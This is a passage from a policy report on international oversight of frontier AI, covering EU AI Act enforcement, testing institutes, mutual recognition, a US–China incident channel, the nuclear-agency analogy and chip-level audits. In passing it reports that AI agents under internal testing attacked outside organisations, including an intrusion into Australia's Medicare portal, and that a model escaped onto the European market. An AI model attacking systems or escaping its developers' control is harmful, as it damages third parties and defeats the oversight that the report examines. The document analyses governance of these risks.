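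Waiting is also risky, because a government that fears losing a race may never finish its domestic rules unless its rivals accept similar ones. Ho and colleagues note that opponents of regulation already warn about falling behind other countries, and that this pressure may grow as AI improves. As a compromise, Trager and colleagues propose starting with a small group of countries that trust one another and letting others join later.

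### The European Union as a test case

The European Union shows how much authority countries can choose to transfer. Its AI Act gives the European Commission powers that no other international body has over general-purpose models.

The European Commission normally starts by asking questions. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can require a developer to supply documents by a deadline, and it can fine a developer that gives incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, a power that took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

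The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, rather than the fixed €15 million, once turnover passes

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million.

#### Enforcement so far

On 29 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests. One set asked developers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the recipients included Chinese companies and stresses that a request does not establish a breach. Developers have extra time to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025.

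Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the first serious dispute in October. The AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents attacked other organisations. A panel of 60 scientific experts is advising the office. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

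*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Some argue that it does not, because it covers only models already on the market and the agents were in internal tests. A Commission official told reporters that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. This broad reading could set off the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

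A practical weakness of the official's reading is that the Commission could act after an agent had escaped and done harm in Europe but could not inspect the test beforehand. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would probably fall outside the Act unless it affected the European market.

By mid-October the Commission had asked questions but had not announced a fine or taken a frontier model off the market. Either step would test its political strength as well as its legal powers. European companies depend on American models, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he said discriminated against American technology companies.

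#### What the Union has that other bodies lack

A release rule does not have to come from a single nation. The European Commission can compel evidence, exclude a product from 27 countries and help decide how much risk their residents face. It has these powers because member states agreed in treaties to let the Union make binding law, and because an elected parliament and national ministers passed the AI Act. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the Union's courts. But the Commission has no bailiffs of its own and relies on national procedures to collect an unpaid fine, under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

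National authorities in member states enforce the EU AI Act for most AI systems other than general-purpose models, and the Act does not cover national security. If French intelligence knew that a foreign power was using a particular model to attack hospitals, the EU's AI Office would have no right to see the evidence, although France could choose to share it.

Independent specialists drafted a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, but developers that don't sign must still meet their legal duties under the Act. A new global body could copy the code in months, but the courts and lawmaking powers that support the European system took decades to build.

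### Testing institutes and a human rights treaty

Cooperation outside the EU is looser. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their public AI testing institutes in a network. Several institutes ran a first joint exercise that November on Meta's Llama 3.1, partly to learn whether different laboratories would get the same results. Llama is an open-weight model, so they did not need Meta's permission to test it. The network can compare methods, but it cannot demand access to a closed model or issue binding certificates.

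One strong institute can serve many countries. The UK AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, drawing on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Few of these systems can have been British, since American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to Stanford figures that Lee and Hedlin cite in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*.

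Lee and Hedlin put the British institute's budget at almost $90 million a year and CAISI's at $15 million, somewhat more than the Associated Press reported. So British taxpayers are paying for tests that help protect users of American models everywhere. This can last only while American developers give the British institute access and the US government does not object.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must ensure that public bodies use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom over how to deal with private companies, and do not have to apply the convention to national security.

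Under the treaty, each country must set up its own oversight. Representatives of member countries meet to discuss how the treaty is working and can help to settle disputes, but they cannot fine a developer or withdraw a model. The treaty may lead a country to pass a better law, but the country must still write and enforce that law itself.

### Mutual recognition and the G7

Google wants countries to accept one another's checks, an arrangement called mutual recognition. If the American standards body it proposes verified a model, other countries with a recognition agreement would automatically treat it as verified. A developer could then complete one set of tests instead of dozens, and small countries would get the results of tests they could not run themselves.

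Medicine regulators take a more cautious approach. The European Union and the United States recognise each other's inspections of most medicine factories, so European inspectors rarely have to repeat a visit by their American colleagues, but neither side automatically accepts the other's decision to approve a medicine. Under a similar AI agreement, Europe could accept an American laboratory's finding that a model broke into three out of ten test networks, while European officials would decide whether the model was safe enough.

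Under Google's version, "verified" would also include the American body's judgment of what is acceptable. A foreign government would have to trust a board that includes developers' representatives. At first, it would also have to trust audits based on each developer's own safety framework.

Countries also disagree about which models to check. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the jurisdictions it studied address the same four functions in similar terms, but their laws differ in legal force and in the models they cover. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define which models are in scope, 15 use a written description or the kind of content the model produces. Those 15 could not tell from a certificate based on 10^26 operations whether a model falls under their rules. For now, recognising individual test results is more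 realistic than recognising a whole certificate.

#### The offer at Evian

In June 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies joined the G7 leaders for lunch in Evian, France. Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would cooperate closely with other democracies, and Dario Amodei urged governments not to "splinter". Sam Altman told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

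Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should accept the proposal only if they and civil society help write the standards and countries enforce them. The article points to FATF, which the G7 created in 1989, and to the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. An international committee of banking supervisors wrote those rules after the 2008 financial crisis, but national regulators enforced them.

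FATF shows the strengths and weaknesses of such standards. In February 2023 it put South Africa on its "grey list" of countries with poor controls on money laundering. A listing usually leads foreign banks to check a country's customers more closely, which gave South Africa a reason to improve its laws and enforcement. FATF removed it from the list in October 2025. But FATF did not list the United States after rating it non-compliant in 2016 on identifying the real owners of companies. A US-led AI body would probably be even less willing to act against its most powerful member.

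### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's officials inspect their developers soon, but each has an interest in hearing about an accident early. At their September 2026 summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and other news reports. The two governments published almost matching texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

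In a speech that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had begun the dialogue and were establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government has promised to accept the other's test results or to delay a model because of them.

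A more basic problem, according to Lee and Hedlin, is that a government can only pass on what it knows, and no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The White House Accord does not require such reports either. Some state laws do, but the reports go to state officials. The Super Intelligence Force's planned reporting system would not fill the gap unless someone else made it binding.

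China's government has more authority over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin note that it divides AI oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no specialised body like CAISI. An official in Beijing might therefore have to consult several of them before answering an urgent American question.

OpenAI told the Australian government about its intrusion into the Medicare portal 84 days after it happened, which shows how long a warning might take. A direct line between capitals would have saved a few hours at most. Congress could do more to speed up warnings by requiring companies to look for such incidents and report them promptly than diplomats could by improving the line.

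### The atomic agency as a model

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the most common comparison for a stronger AI body, but its powers are narrower than people often assume. National regulators, not the agency, license nuclear power plants, though they can use the safety standards it publishes. The agency's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and report what they find to a board of 35 member states. The board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that national customs officers and banks then have to apply.

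Referral to the UN Security Council can be slow. An opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran in August 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the council in February 2006, and the council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the revelation. A frontier AI developer might release several generations of models in that time. Trager and colleagues criticise the referral process as slow and highly political, and prefer to let national regulators respond directly.

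| Task | Nuclear energy | A similar system for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| License facilities or models | National regulators | National regulators, or the European Commission for general-purpose models |
| Inspect | International inspectors, under agreements with states | International inspectors, if states admit them |
| Decide whether a state has broken its promises | The agency's board | A board of member states |
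| Impose sanctions | The Security Council or individual states | Individual states or groups of them |

The Security Council would be a poor enforcer of AI rules because the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, can both veto its decisions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids part of this problem by requiring inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept them voluntarily. An AI agency on the same terms would exempt the United States and China, the countries that most need inspecting.

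The politics of AI also differ from those of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the bombing of Hiroshima produced broad agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons, and that no such agreement yet exists for AI. The nuclear powers shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting the bomb, whereas the leading AI countries want to sell their models abroad.

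#### What inspectors could check

Inspection is the part of the nuclear model that would transfer best to AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a national regulator has legal authority at home but little reach abroad, while a treaty could let inspectors into every member country. *Beyond Training* similarly gives national regulators the advantage in enforcement and international bodies the advantage in verification. A rival is more likely to believe a neutral inspector than a government's assurance about its own companies.

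Belfield describes one possible method. An auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, and a chip that is busy with secret training cannot answer in time. Suppose a data centre reports that 20,000 chips are idle but is using 2,000 of them, a tenth, to train a model. If the auditor challenges 30 chips, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96 per cent.

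The auditor would not see the model or the data, which makes the method easier for a government to accept. But it works only on chips the auditor knows about, so inspectors would also need a reliable register of chips and a way to look for hidden data centres. The method also shows only that a chip is busy, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing to tell whether a declared training run followed the safety rules.

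Tools for checking this without exposing a developer's secrets are less advanced. *Beyond Training* finds that two of them, cryptographic proofs about a model's calculations and certificates of the work a chip has done, exist in research but not as products that a regulator could require. Until such products are available, an inspector who wants to know what a model can do has to test it, and only the developer or its government can grant access.
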